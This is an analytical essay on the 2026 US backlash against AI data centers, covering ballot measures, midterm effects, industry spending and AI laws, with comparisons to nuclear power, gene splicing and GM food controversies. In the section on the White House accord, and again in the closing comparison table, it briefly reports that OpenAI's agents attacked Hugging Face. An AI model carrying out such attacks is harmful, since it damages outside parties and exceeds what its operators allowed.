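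For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon interviewed people who worked on federal health and transportation policy. He concluded that for policy to change, officials must see a condition as a problem, someone must have a workable proposal ready, and politics must favor action. These develop separately, and the chance to combine them is usually brief. The theory is more useful for identifying which of the three was missing before a law passed than for explaining the law afterward, since every law has a problem, a proposal and a majority behind it.

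Residents raised the problem of data centers, and moratoriums were already an established planning tool, so only political will was missing. No national disaster set off the opposition, but many towns had something close to a focusing event of their own, because news that the council plans to rezone a neighboring farm is sudden, local and threatening.

### From voters to town halls

In April 2026, Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections, listed five local data center measures due for a vote that year (*Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*). By early November, voters had decided 47, including 41 on Election Day. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), also published by Ballotpedia, reports that voters sided against data centers in 40 of those 41.

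Voters approved 27 measures against data centers and rejected 13 in favor of them. The New Republic's *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* incorrectly describes this as 40 restrictions passing.

| Decision on November 3 | Measures |
| --- | --- |
| Approved a full or partial ban | 17 |
| Approved a six-month moratorium | 3 |
| Approved zoning rules, voter approval requirements or financial guarantees | 5 |
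| Approved an advisory statement against data centers | 2 |
| Rejected rezoning or another step toward development | 6 |
| Rejected an advisory statement in favor of data centers | 7 |
| Rejected a review requirement (Harwood, North Dakota) | 1 |

Nine of the 40 were advisory and changed no rule. Some of the others had immediate consequences. In Wilmington, Ohio, a residents' group needed 1,122 signatures to challenge the rezoning of four parcels for a $6 billion data center and filed 1,529. In November, voters rejected the rezoning of all four parcels.

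Few people voted on the local measures. In *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson*, Slade, Stockton and colleagues count 265,967 votes, 77 percent of them for restrictions. They write for More Perfect Union, an advocacy outlet, and their totals for the number of measures are inconsistent, so the figures are approximate. The towns were also not a random sample, because many of the measures reached the ballot only where opponents had organized. But when officials in Boulder City, Nevada, asked voters to allow data centers on a tract of public land, the voters refused.

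Opponents did not always win. In Joplin, Missouri, they collected about 2,800 of the 5,000 signatures they needed. A judge in Independence, Missouri, ruled that voters could not use a referendum to overturn a tax incentive for a data center. In Mason, Michigan, the council repealed the ordinance that petitioners were challenging, and the mayor said the council could re-enact the same rules at its next meeting.

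Local votes also let opponents bypass their state government. Three of the new moratoriums are in Maine, where the governor had vetoed a statewide one in the spring. These votes are the clearest case of opinion changing policy, because voters made the decision themselves.

### The Texas pause

In August 2026, Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, paused approvals for new data centers, though in 2025 he had predicted that his state would be the "epicenter of AI development." *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) describes a halt to permits, while Slade and colleagues describe a pause on new grid connections during an energy audit, and neither is a ban on construction. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, found that the state was still issuing some permits, and officials then shut down the automatic system that issued them.

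Besides public anger, Abbott faced a backlog of requests for grid power. It had passed 474 gigawatts by August, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026), though many of those projects will never be built.

The requests had been piling up for some time, though, and Abbott changed course three months before an election, probably because the politics had changed. He lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who called his pause one "in name only" and promised a real moratorium. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican campaign manager who now runs a group concerned with AI safety, thought Abbott might have done better if he had acted earlier, but doubted he would have won.

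### Did data centers decide the midterms?

Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, and took six governorships from Republicans. Democrats with hard-line positions on data centers ended long periods of Republican control in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

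In NBC's exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers either "crucial" to their vote for Congress (23 percent) or a "major" factor in it (33 percent). In an NBC poll in October, only 3 percent had named data centers as the country's most important issue. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argues that these results are compatible, because even 3 percent is far more than anyone would have expected in 2024, and voters who put the cost of living first may have been thinking partly of electricity bills.

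CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters who opposed a data center in their community backed Democrats. However, most Republicans also opposed one and still voted for Republican candidates, so the issue did not outweigh party for them.

Campaigns thought data centers would move votes. Otterbein and Thompson (2026), in *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war*, report that Democrats spent $140 million on data center ads in the general election, Republicans $28 million and independents $5 million. More than half of the total went to Ohio, Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania. In Ohio, Democrats spent nearly $28 million and Republicans nothing. NPR's *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) found that spending for the two parties' candidates had been almost equal from January to August, at a little over $20 million each, and that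 both sides had made much the same case against the industry.

Political ads on Facebook and Instagram also turned against data centers. In January, 42 percent of political ads that mentioned data centers supported them and 31 percent criticized them, according to Pew Research Center's *On Facebook and Instagram, Political Ads Are Increasingly Critical of Data Centers* (2026). In October, 3 percent supported them and 57 percent criticized them. Among ads for candidates of either party, fewer than 1 percent supported data centers.

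Ad spending is evidence of what consultants believed would work, and they disagreed. *The AI Election* (2026), by Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against the large technology companies, found ads on technology companies' accountability in 136 races and argued that campaigns would not have paid for them without testing the message first. Operatives from both parties told the New York Post just before the vote that attacks on data centers were performing poorly. But in a private August memo, described in TechRadar's *Fox News’ pro-data center coverage explodes 420% following GOP warning* (2026), the Republican committee for Senate races had judged the Ohio Democrat Sherrod Brown's attacks unusually effective. The memo also asked technology companies for help, so the committee had a reason to sound alarmed.

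Results by candidate do not settle whether campaigning on data centers helped. Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than other Democrats, according to an analysis on X that Reason cites. Reason suggests that the issue stopped setting Democrats apart once Republicans also turned against data centers. Campaigns also buy the most ads in close races, where the winner's margin is small whatever the ads are about.

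Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the next day had records favoring faster AI development. Newsweek's ratings also put the average Republican in Congress on the same side on data centers, so most defeated Republicans would have had such records even if the issue had not influenced any votes. A fair test would compare them with Republicans who held similar seats.

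New Jersey's 2nd congressional district shows how hard it is to separate the causes of an election result. Jeff Van Drew, the Republican incumbent, won by 17 points in 2024 and lost by three in 2026. He had supported an unpopular data center in Vineland, in Cumberland County, and then backed away from it. His opponent, Zack Mullock, did best in that county. But Mullock told The New Republic that voters mostly wanted to know whether he would be a decent human being, with affordability a distant second. He was not sure how much data centers had contributed to his win.

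Democrats would probably have won Congress without the data center issue, since voters were unhappy with President Trump, prices and the war with Iran. Adam Kovacevich, whose group Chamber of Progress represents technology companies, called attempts to make the vote an AI election "wish-casting." The issue may still have added to Democratic margins where people were already fighting a particular project. Officials may also act on what they think the election meant. Blair Levin, a policy analyst quoted in Al Bayan, thinks local politicians have learned that blocking a data center, or making one more expensive, can win votes.

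### What the AI industry's money bought

By late October, Leading the Future, the industry's main political fund, had raised about $125.8 million, according to Truthdig's *Data Center Group Spent Millions to Influence Ohio Election* (2026). All but about $800,000 came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, its two founders, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and Brockman's wife.

A rival network, Public First, supported candidates who wanted stricter rules. According to HR NEWS (2026), a newsletter that summarizes The Intercept's analysis of federal records, Anthropic gave a nonprofit in that network $20 million, reportedly on the condition that none of it be spent on elections. AI companies or their executives therefore backed both sides of the fight over AI rules.

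The AI industry's political network and Public First's had their biggest contest in a June primary in Manhattan. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a state legislator who had written New York's AI safety law. The industry's network spent roughly $8.2 million against him, and Public First's spent roughly $13.2 million for him. He lost by about four points to Micah Lasher, who had the governor's endorsement and $10 million of support from a group backed by Michael Bloomberg. Some observers thought Leading the Future's attacks had nonetheless helped Bores by making him known as the industry's enemy.

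The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries and then largely withdrew. Only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested general election races. In South Carolina, Leading the Future supported Senator Darline Graham, whose opponent, Annie Andrews, ran ads calling her "Data Center Darline." Graham lost. IBTimes Australia's *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress* says that groups focused on AI safety did well. But Public First's network had spent only $1.1 million on the general election by October 26, and The Intercept found that most of both networks' spending went to safe seats. Wins in safe seats are weak evidence of influence with voters, though the spending may have earned some goodwill in Congress.

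Build American AI, the nonprofit linked to Leading the Future, bought at least $5 million of television ads in Ohio, Wisconsin and Kansas that praised the jobs data centers bring without endorsing a candidate. AdImpact, the firm behind the $173 million figure, had told Axios that it could not identify any overtly positive ad. AdImpact may have looked only at ads about candidates, so its description of the advertising as almost entirely negative may be slightly too strong.

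### What the new officeholders have proposed

Newly elected governors can act sooner than Congress. Hinojosa wants a moratorium on new data centers in Texas, an end to the industry's tax breaks and a rule that developers pay the full cost of their electricity. Ending the tax breaks would normally require legislation, and Republicans kept the Texas Senate. Forecasts of the damage to the industry depend on legislatures passing such proposals. Goldman Sachs warned that short moratoriums could affect about 45 percent of planned capacity, and the insurer Allianz estimated that 47 gigawatts of projects were at risk. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* cites other analysts who think tighter regulation is more likely than outright bans.

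By Slade and colleagues' count, at least 47 members of the Congress that meets in January 2027, far from a majority, ran on a federal data center moratorium. Lau and colleagues describe more activity on oversight and model safety. Representative Lori Trahan is revising the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Her draft would also require audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Her Republican co-author has not agreed to the changes. More than two dozen House members have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, led by members of both parties, which plans to advise Congress when an AI system malfunctions.

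Some lawmakers would like a special committee on AI, but incoming committee leaders have lobbied against it to protect their own jurisdictions. Legislation faces larger obstacles, because the 56 Democrats in the Senate are short of the 60 votes most bills need and Trump can veto any bill that passes. In Kingdon's terms, Democrats have a problem and several proposals ready but not enough political support to pass them. Until that changes, hearings and subpoenas are the easiest way for them to keep their promises to voters.

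### Laws that did not start with voters

Public support was not enough to pass California's first frontier AI safety bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024 although polls by its supporters had found majorities in favor. He asked a group of academics for advice, and their report shaped the narrower, milder law he signed a year later. That law had Anthropic's endorsement and met less opposition from companies. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state.

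New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law, and it takes effect in January 2027. Most American voters still supported building data centers three months before the legislature's vote, so the backlash cannot explain the bill.

Illinois passed its own frontier AI law later, when data centers were already a contested issue there, so timing alone can't rule out an effect of the backlash. In November, Illinois towns opposed data centers in seven advisory votes, but those votes were about local development, not the safety of AI models. In all three states, broad public approval of AI regulation probably made it safe for legislators to vote yes, but I would be surprised if many of them felt much pressure to do so.

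The White House accord of September 29, 2026, is harder to classify. Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The Associated Press described it as a form of self-policing, and nobody can enforce it in court. The events just before it mostly concerned AI models. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies. Days before the signing, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after another incident.

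Public opinion may have affected the timing of the voluntary accord, but it does not seem to have shaped the contents. Executives and safety experts discuss outside auditors and board committees, but hardly anyone asks for them at zoning hearings. The signing came five weeks before an election, and polls that month found that most Americans wanted AI development to slow down. Trump had also just dismissed critics of AI and data centers as part of a conspiracy, and a voluntary accord let him respond without conceding that they were right.

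Officials have also acted on AI for national security reasons with little public involvement, as when they restricted Anthropic's models in June. In November, House leaders of both parties supported using the annual defense bill to limit chip sales to China. They were reacting partly to allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer, had helped supply restricted chips to China.

### Who pays for the power

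Companies have conceded the most on electricity. In January 2026, Microsoft promised to pay rates high enough to cover its data centers' power costs and to stop asking towns for property tax breaks. In March, seven companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed a White House pledge to pay for the new power plants and grid upgrades their data centers need. Public opposition is the most likely reason, since companies don't usually volunteer to pay more. The pledges are cheap compared with the cost of a blocked project.

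A data center that pays its own electricity bill can still raise everyone else's. Suppose households in a region buy 90 units of power at $10 each, for $900. A data center then needs 10 units, and the extra demand pushes the market price to $12. The data center pays its full $120, but the households now pay $1,080, $180 more than before. Anthropic said in February that it would try to estimate and cover price increases of this kind. That is a more demanding promise than paying its own bill, and outsiders will find it hard to check.

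Senate Republicans advanced the Ratepayer Protection Act. According to American Journal News' *Data center donors pour millions into competitive U.S. Senate races* (2026), the bill would require state utility commissions to hold hearings and consider cost-sharing standards, but not to adopt any. Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, called the bill "fakery."

Voters have a more direct way to influence electricity bills in states that elect their utility regulators. Jacobson reports in *Ballot box uprising reveals 'thorny issue' likely to aggravate GOP for years* that Democrats won control of Georgia's Public Service Commission in November for the first time in decades. The commission oversees Georgia Power's electricity contracts with very large customers, so it can decide how much of the cost of new power plants households pay.

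### Remedies that miss the grievance

Many of these measures address a different worry from the one that brought people to the meeting or the polls.

| Measure | What it can change | What it leaves alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Local ban or moratorium | Construction in one town | AI models, and construction elsewhere |
| Texas pause | How soon new sites get power | Sites already connected |
| Company pledges on power | Who pays for plants and power lines | Water, noise and land |
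| State frontier AI laws | What developers disclose about dangerous models | Electricity bills and jobs |
| White House accord | Checks inside six companies | Anything a company later decides to ignore |

None of these policies does much about the most common fear, that AI will eliminate jobs. Voters who backed a ban out of worry about uncontrollable AI also gained little, because a company can train the same model in another state. Al Bayan notes that training is especially easy to move because it does not need to happen close to users. The newspaper found no evidence so far of a mass departure from the United States.

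If enough places refuse new data centers, they could together cause a shortage of computing power. A shortage would slow every developer, which no safety law now in force tries to do. The slowdown would not make any particular model safer, and the shortage would favor companies that already own data centers over newcomers.

Sometimes residents need officials to enforce existing rules. The New Republic reports that an August investigation by Floodlight News and The Guardian found that the Vineland data center had been running dozens of gas generators without permits. New Jersey's environmental department then fined the operator $1.1 million and told it to apply for permits or stop by November 6. The developers are contesting the fine and have reportedly kept the generators running. More than 100 New Jersey municipalities have banned data centers, but those bans don't help Vineland residents,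 who said after the election that the noise was louder than ever.

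## How did governments respond to public fear of nuclear power, gene splicing and GM food?

Governments responded to earlier technology scares by hiding a report, rewriting safety rules, pausing research and refusing to approve new products. Some restrictions lasted months and others years, and their length had little to do with how many people the technology had hurt. The effects of a backlash are also easy to overstate. American utilities had almost stopped ordering nuclear reactors before the Three Mile Island accident, which people usually blame for the decline.

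### Windscale, 1957

In October 1957 a fire broke out in one of the two reactors at Windscale, on the coast of northwest England, that made plutonium for British nuclear weapons. According to *England's Windscale Reactor Releases Radiation* (Flynn, 2023), the fire released radioactive iodine, cesium and strontium, and officials confiscated milk from 200 square miles of countryside. The accident itself was therefore never a secret.

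Sir William Penney, who ran Britain's atomic weapons laboratory, led the official inquiry. His committee interviewed 37 people, examined 73 exhibits and finished on October 26, according to the introduction to a reprint of its *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile on 10 October 1957*. On November 8 the government published a White Paper, an official statement of its position, based on Penney's work, but it kept the report itself secret until January 1988.

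Prime Minister Harold Macmillan made that decision. He ordered a rewrite after members of the Atomic Energy Authority, which ran Windscale, told him they were concerned about the findings. The Los Angeles Times' *British Nuclear Accident Cover-up Stirs Controversy* reports that he told his Cabinet it would not be in the public interest to publish the original. He had also received warnings that publication would damage confidence in the nuclear industry, according to Learning on Screen's *Windscale accident papers released* (1988), a catalog entry for a television news report.

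When the papers came out, the opposition politician Robin Cook complained that the government had trusted the Americans with information it kept from its own people. An energy minister, Michael Spicer, replied that the papers contained nothing new about the causes or effects of the fire (Hansard (1988)). Both could be right, since a government can publish the main facts and still hide its investigators' opinions.

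The public waited until 1982 for official estimates of the health effects. Bellona, an environmental campaign group, reports that Britain's radiation protection board then attributed 32 deaths and at least 260 cancer cases to the fire, and that some independent experts put the deaths above a thousand. Scientists calculate such figures from estimated radiation doses because nobody can tell which cancers the fire caused.

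Windscale's two reactors never ran again. Parliament passed a law in 1959 that put commercial reactors under government inspectors, and Britain went on building nuclear power stations. Secrecy may have helped prevent a backlash, but there was little public fear to contain. *Three Mile Island* (J. Samuel Walker, 2004) cites a February 1956 poll in which 69 percent of Americans surveyed had "no fear" of a nuclear plant in their community.

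### Three Mile Island, 1979

*The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a utility that hides safety problems at a nuclear plant, opened in more than 600 American theaters on March 16, 1979. In one scene, a physicist warns that a meltdown could leave an area the size of Pennsylvania uninhabitable. Twelve days later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partially melted down.

The accident began with a routine failure of some water pumps. A valve opened to relieve pressure and then stuck open, but control room instruments indicated that it had closed. The operators did not realize that the reactor was losing cooling water, and they cut back the emergency supply. The core overheated, and large parts of it melted.

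Very little radiation escaped. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American reactors, reports in its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* that about two million people nearby received an average dose of 1 millirem, compared with about 6 from a chest X-ray. The largest possible dose at the edge of the site was below 100 millirems, less than people in the area get from natural sources in a year. The agency was defending its own record, but researchers at Columbia University and the University of Pittsburgh also found negligible effects on physical health. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, concluded that the main health effect was mental distress.

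Official statements probably added to that distress. The day after the accident, residents heard that the danger off the site was over. A day later, Governor Richard Thornburgh advised pregnant women and preschool children near the plant to leave. Over the weekend, regulators publicly worried that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor might explode, and discussed a wider evacuation. The fear of an explosion rested on a mistaken calculation, and the bubble was gone by Tuesday.

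Officials also disagreed about whether to hand out potassium iodide, which protects the thyroid from radioactive iodine. The federal health secretary, Joseph Califano, urged the state to distribute it, and a manufacturer rushed about 236,000 bottles to the area. State health officials left them in a warehouse. They estimated the highest likely dose at about 80 millirems, far below the 10,000 at which federal guidelines recommended the drug, and they feared that handing it out would cause panic.

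Congress then obtained recordings of the commission's private meetings, and the press published extracts. In one, the chairman, Joseph Hendrie, said that he and the governor were "like a couple of blind men staggering around making decisions." The share of local residents who approved of the government's handling of the accident fell from 69 percent in April 1979 to 32 percent the following March.

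National opinion also shifted, though polls differ on how far. Walker, whose history the commission sponsored but did not control, compares several. In a New York Times–CBS poll, approval of building more nuclear plants fell from 69 percent in July 1977 to 46 percent a week after the accident, and disapproval of having one in the respondent's own community rose from 33 to 56 percent. In a Harris poll, support fell only from 57 percent in October 1978 to 52 percent in April 1979. Because the Harris comparison starts later, some of the larger drop may have come before the accident. No poll can separate the effect of the accident from that of the film. In a Gallup poll that April, 65 percent still opposed closing all the country's reactors.

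### Did the backlash kill nuclear power?

Reason has argued that the antinuclear movement of the 1970s "effectively destroyed" civilian nuclear power in America. Walker's figures for reactor orders do not fit that claim well.

| Period | Reactors ordered by US utilities | Average per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1955–1965 | 22 | 2 |
| 1966–1968 | 68 | 23 |
| 1971–1973 | 106 | 35 |
| 1975–1978 | 11 | 3 |

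Reactor orders had fallen by more than 90 percent before the accident. The oil crisis of 1973 raised utilities' fuel bills, inflation made borrowing expensive, and demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected. Utilities cut back on coal plants too, but they cut nuclear plants more because those cost more to build. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6* recounts from a government report that in 1974 utilities announced they were deferring about half of all nuclear projects and canceling nine reactors. The report cited worsening finances and lower forecasts of demand.

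Most voters did not share the activists' fears in those years. In 1976 California voters rejected a measure to restrict nuclear power by two to one, and six other states voted down similar proposals. In November 2026, by contrast, voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 measures, although these were local rather than statewide.

Opponents still had some effect, partly by raising costs. They persuaded utilities to build cooling towers to keep hot water from damaging rivers and lakes. In 1971 they won a court ruling that forced regulators to consider environmental effects more fully for every plant then under construction or review. The effects of their objections and of the utilities' financial problems are therefore hard to separate completely. Axios' *How the AI backlash could cost investors* (2026) makes the more defensible claim that protest "played a role" in slowing nuclear power.

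The accident made recovery much less likely. By early 1985, utilities had canceled 28 more plants, some of them nearly finished, and new safety rules had made the rest more expensive. Builders started no new reactors between 1977 and 2013. *Nuclear Power in the USA*, published by the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, puts the gap down largely to cheaper gas and a history of construction delays. A fall in data center construction after 2026 would be just as hard to interpret, because power shortages or tight credit could also stop projects.

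### New rules and an unlikely ally

The US government did not abandon nuclear power after Three Mile Island. Kemeny's commission came close to recommending a moratorium on new construction permits but lacked a majority. President Carter said the country did not have "the luxury" of giving up the technology. Regulators paused licensing, then resumed it in stages, allowing low-power tests in February 1980 and full operation that August.

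They also changed how plants operate. Companies had to improve operators' training, install clearer instruments and prepare emergency plans for the area within about ten miles. The commission stationed at least two inspectors at every plant and connected each plant to its headquarters by direct telephone line. The industry founded its own inspection body because executives realized that one badly run plant could ruin the whole industry. Plants typically produced 50 to 60 percent of their possible output in the 1970s and about 70 percent a decade later. Safety indicators, such as the number of emergency shutdowns, also improved.

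The new rules did not restore trust near the plant. In early 1980 the cleanup crew needed to release radioactive krypton gas from the damaged building. About 500 people packed a meeting in nearby Middletown, and some shouted "liar" and "murderer" at federal officials. Thornburgh then asked the Union of Concerned Scientists, one of the industry's best-known critics, for a second opinion. Its experts agreed that venting the gas would not endanger anyone's physical health but warned that it would cause stress. The governor backed the plan, and the company vented the gas over 15 days that summer while residents mostly stayed calm. Walker thinks Thornburgh's approach helped, and it makes sense that people might believe a critic who had no reason to reassure them.

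### The gene splicers' pause

Gene splicing, or recombinant DNA research, joins DNA from different organisms and puts it into a living cell that can copy it. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, planned to take DNA from a monkey virus that caused tumors in rodents and put it into a relative of a common gut bacterium. Other scientists worried that the bacteria might escape and infect people, and he postponed the experiment.

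In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter that asked scientists everywhere to hold off on certain experiments until they understood the risks. No one had fallen ill and no law required researchers to comply, but they seem to have done so. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California. They agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the estimated danger, and to keep postponing the riskiest experiments.

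The National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, turned this agreement into detailed guidelines in June 1976. Laboratories that ignored them could lose their grants. Private companies did not depend on that money, so their compliance was voluntary.

Many residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had no part in this and were not satisfied. Harvard planned to build a special laboratory there, and a local weekly newspaper published an exposé. The city council held two hearings before overflow crowds. On July 7, 1976, it voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that required the two highest levels of containment, according to *Current Opinion* in Science for the People, a magazine by politically radical scientists. The council also appointed a review board of residents, including a nurse, a doctor, a structural engineer and a former mayor.

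The board heard 75 hours of testimony and deliberated for another 25, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. In January 1977 it concluded unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the federal ones. The council adopted nearly all its recommendations the next month. Even Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had led the campaign for a ban, voted in favor.

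The restrictions lasted about seven months. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reports that the council extended the original three months by four, while Gizmodo Australia says three. During that time, the biologist Tom Maniatis moved his laboratory to New York State. The ordinance that replaced the moratorium required laboratories to train their staff and submit a safety manual to a city committee, and it is still in force.

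Some fear remained after the vote. Vellucci later wrote to the National Academy of Sciences about newspaper reports of an orange-eyed creature in one New England town and a hairy, nine-foot one in another. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on gene splicing within a few years, but none passed. As experiments continued without causing any known illness, federal officials relaxed their guidelines.

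Cambridge later became a center of the biotechnology industry. Cambridge Day says the debate led to the boom, while The Harvard Crimson argues more modestly that the ordinance gave companies stable and predictable rules. Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology would probably have attracted many companies anyway, but the rules evidently did not drive the industry out.

### Pusztai's potatoes

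In August 1998, Árpád Pusztai, a researcher at the Rowett Research Institute in Aberdeen, Scotland, said on the British television program *World in Action* that rats fed genetically modified (GM) potatoes had grown less and had weaker immune systems. He had not yet published the experiment or had other scientists check it.

Pusztai's institute said he had no evidence for his claims and suspended him, according to FWi's *Pusztai’s GM work ‘flawed’* (1999). Reporters could not easily tell what he had found. A week after the broadcast, BioCentury's *Boiled potato* (1998) said the furor rested on "the wrong results" and described a gene from the jack bean. But Collins explains in *There's no gain to anyone in publishing flawed work in serious journals* that Pusztai's potatoes carried a gene from the snowdrop.

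Coverage peaked in February 1999, after a group of scientists publicly supported Pusztai. The *Daily Mail* and other newspapers campaigned against "Frankenstein food," and the *Daily Mirror* drew Prime Minister Tony Blair, who defended GM food, as Frankenstein's monster. Britons had a recent reason to distrust official reassurance, because ministers had told them for years that beef was safe before the government admitted in 1996 that mad cow disease had probably infected people.

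British supermarkets responded faster than Parliament. Two chains began selling a clearly labeled GM tomato purée in 1996, and many customers bought it. By the end of 1999, most big chains had promised to remove GM ingredients from their own-brand food. European surveys show that support for GM food fell in most EU countries between 1996 and 1999, so Pusztai's broadcast cannot explain the whole decline.

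The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, reviewed his data and found flaws in the design, execution and analysis (Royal Society's *Review of data on possible toxicity of GM potatoes* (1999)). He had used too few rats and had not fully controlled their diets. The GM potatoes contained less protein than ordinary ones, and he had no comparison group on a low-protein diet, so the rats might simply have been short of protein (edie's *Royal Society criticises Lancet publication of GM research*).

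Parrott Lab, a plant genetics group at the University of Georgia, also objects to the statistics. Researchers who check 20 separate measurements, each with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, should expect about one false alarm even if the potatoes have no effect. After a standard correction for this problem, the harmful effects in Pusztai's data disappear.

*The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, published part of the work in October 1999. Two of its six referees opposed publication, and Times Higher Education reports that the other four agreed to it to avoid accusations of a cover-up. The editor, Richard Horton, said that publication was "not a vindication" of Pusztai's earlier claims, according to a news story reposted by IATP, an American farm and trade policy group. Macmillan had worried that publishing a sound report would frighten people, whereas these referees seem to have worried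 that rejecting a weak paper would frighten them.

### Europe's halt on approvals

The European Union approved no new GM crops after October 1998. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared they would block approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labeling and on tracing GM ingredients. *European Communities* (Howse and Horn, 2009) describes the halt as a political decision. No EU law imposed it, and EU officials denied it existed.

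The United States, Canada and Argentina, which exported GM crops, complained to the World Trade Organization in 2003. A WTO panel ruled in September 2006 that the EU had applied a general moratorium between June 1999 and August 2003, the month the panel was set up (WTO (2006)). The complainants had dated the moratorium from October 1998, according to ASIL's *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report*. The US Trade Representative's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* says the panel found undue delay in approving 24 of 27 products.

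Supporters on both sides tended to overstate how much the ruling decided. The panel rejected several other complaints against the general moratorium and did not decide whether GM food was safe. It was harder on countries that had banned products the EU had already approved. None of those bans rested on a proper risk assessment, according to InforMEA, a United Nations database on environmental law.

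By then the EU had resumed approvals, starting with a sweet corn in May 2004. *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's defacto GM moratorium*, an article from the EU's research news service CORDIS, quotes a spokesperson as saying that the situation was "fundamentally different" from the one the panel had considered. It also reports American industry groups' claim that the halt had cost exporters about $300 million a year. Since 2015, EU countries have been able to ban the growing of approved GM crops without showing that the crops are dangerous, and more than half have done so. Europe still imports large amounts of GM animal feed.

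Later safety reviews have mostly been reassuring. In 2010 the European Commission summarized 25 years of research it had funded and concluded that GM crops were not inherently riskier than conventionally bred ones. In 2016 the US National Academies reached a similar conclusion about GM foods on the market. Their committee compared long-term disease trends in North America, where people had eaten GM food for two decades, with those in Western Europe, where they had eaten little, and found no sign that the food had caused harm. Weeds that had evolved resistance to herbicides were a real problem for farmers, but Pusztai's warning had been about the safety of eating GM food.

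### Comparing the disputes with AI

| | Nuclear power | Gene splicing | GM food in Europe | AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who revealed the risk? | Scientists, campaigners and accidents | The researchers, then a local newspaper | A scientist on television | Companies, outside evaluators, leaks and residents |
| Had harm occurred? | Estimated deaths from Windscale, no detectable radiation injuries from Three Mile Island | None known | None shown | Some, such as the attack on Hugging Face, but no catastrophe |
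| Who benefited? | Utilities and their customers | Researchers, later patients and drug companies | Seed companies and farmers, with little for shoppers | AI companies and users, with less for data centers' neighbors |
| Did developers warn the public? | Rarely | Yes, before anyone else | No | Yes, repeatedly |
| How long did restrictions last? | About a year for full US operating licenses | About seven months, then permanent local rules | Four to five and a half years, with some growing bans still in force | 18 days for the controls on Anthropic's models, while some local data center bans have no end date |

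Most writers who compare AI with these cases want to predict who will win. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* bases its forecast on the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s, though it acknowledges that many workers fared badly in the decades before wages rose. In the 1970s a nuclear executive dismissed his industry's critics as "latter-day Luddites." He was right that they could not win most elections, but the industry stopped growing anyway.

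Meigs, in *Don't Snuff Out the Data-Center Boom*, prefers the example of Germany, where the Green Party helped bring about the phase-out of nuclear power between 2002 and 2023. He blames the phase-out for high energy prices and sees the same vague anxiety about technology in the opposition to AI. But he concedes that AI's opponents have stronger arguments in some ways, because the technology's risks need serious study. Germany is a better example than the United States of politics ending a technology, since its government closed working plants.

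The New Republic's *The Data Center Backlash Is a Rare Bright Spot in American Politics* welcomes the opposition to data centers and cites Gallup's finding that nuclear plants never drew as much. In that poll, 71 percent opposed a local data center, compared with the 56 percent who disapproved of a local nuclear plant just after Three Mile Island, though different pollsters asked different questions.

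A personal newsletter, *Artificial Debates*, claims that experts and the public disagree more about AI than they did about two earlier technologies at a similar stage. It cites Pew surveys in which 47 percent of AI experts, but only 11 percent of the public, were more excited than concerned. But Slovic's rankings of risks showed a sizable gap over nuclear power too.

Activists have looked for encouragement in the same history. The forum post *Efficacy of AI Activism* draws on campaigns against GM crops and nuclear power to assess whether AI protests could work. One commenter objected that those campaigns had not faced companies willing to spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying. The author replied that the nuclear, fossil fuel and GM industries had enormous resources too. The commenter also doubted that Europe had a moratorium on GM crops, since it imports many GM crops and grows one.

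### Where the comparison breaks down

Asilomar is the precedent AI researchers like best. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute brought many of them to the same conference center, where they drew up 23 principles for developing AI safely. But Berg wrote in 2008 that his success would be hard to repeat. He argued that most gene splicers in the 1970s worked at public institutions and could speak freely, while by 2008 many biologists worked for companies with commercial interests. His objection applies even more strongly to frontier AI. A company that pauses alone may lose customers to its competitors, and no single funder can withhold grants from all of them.

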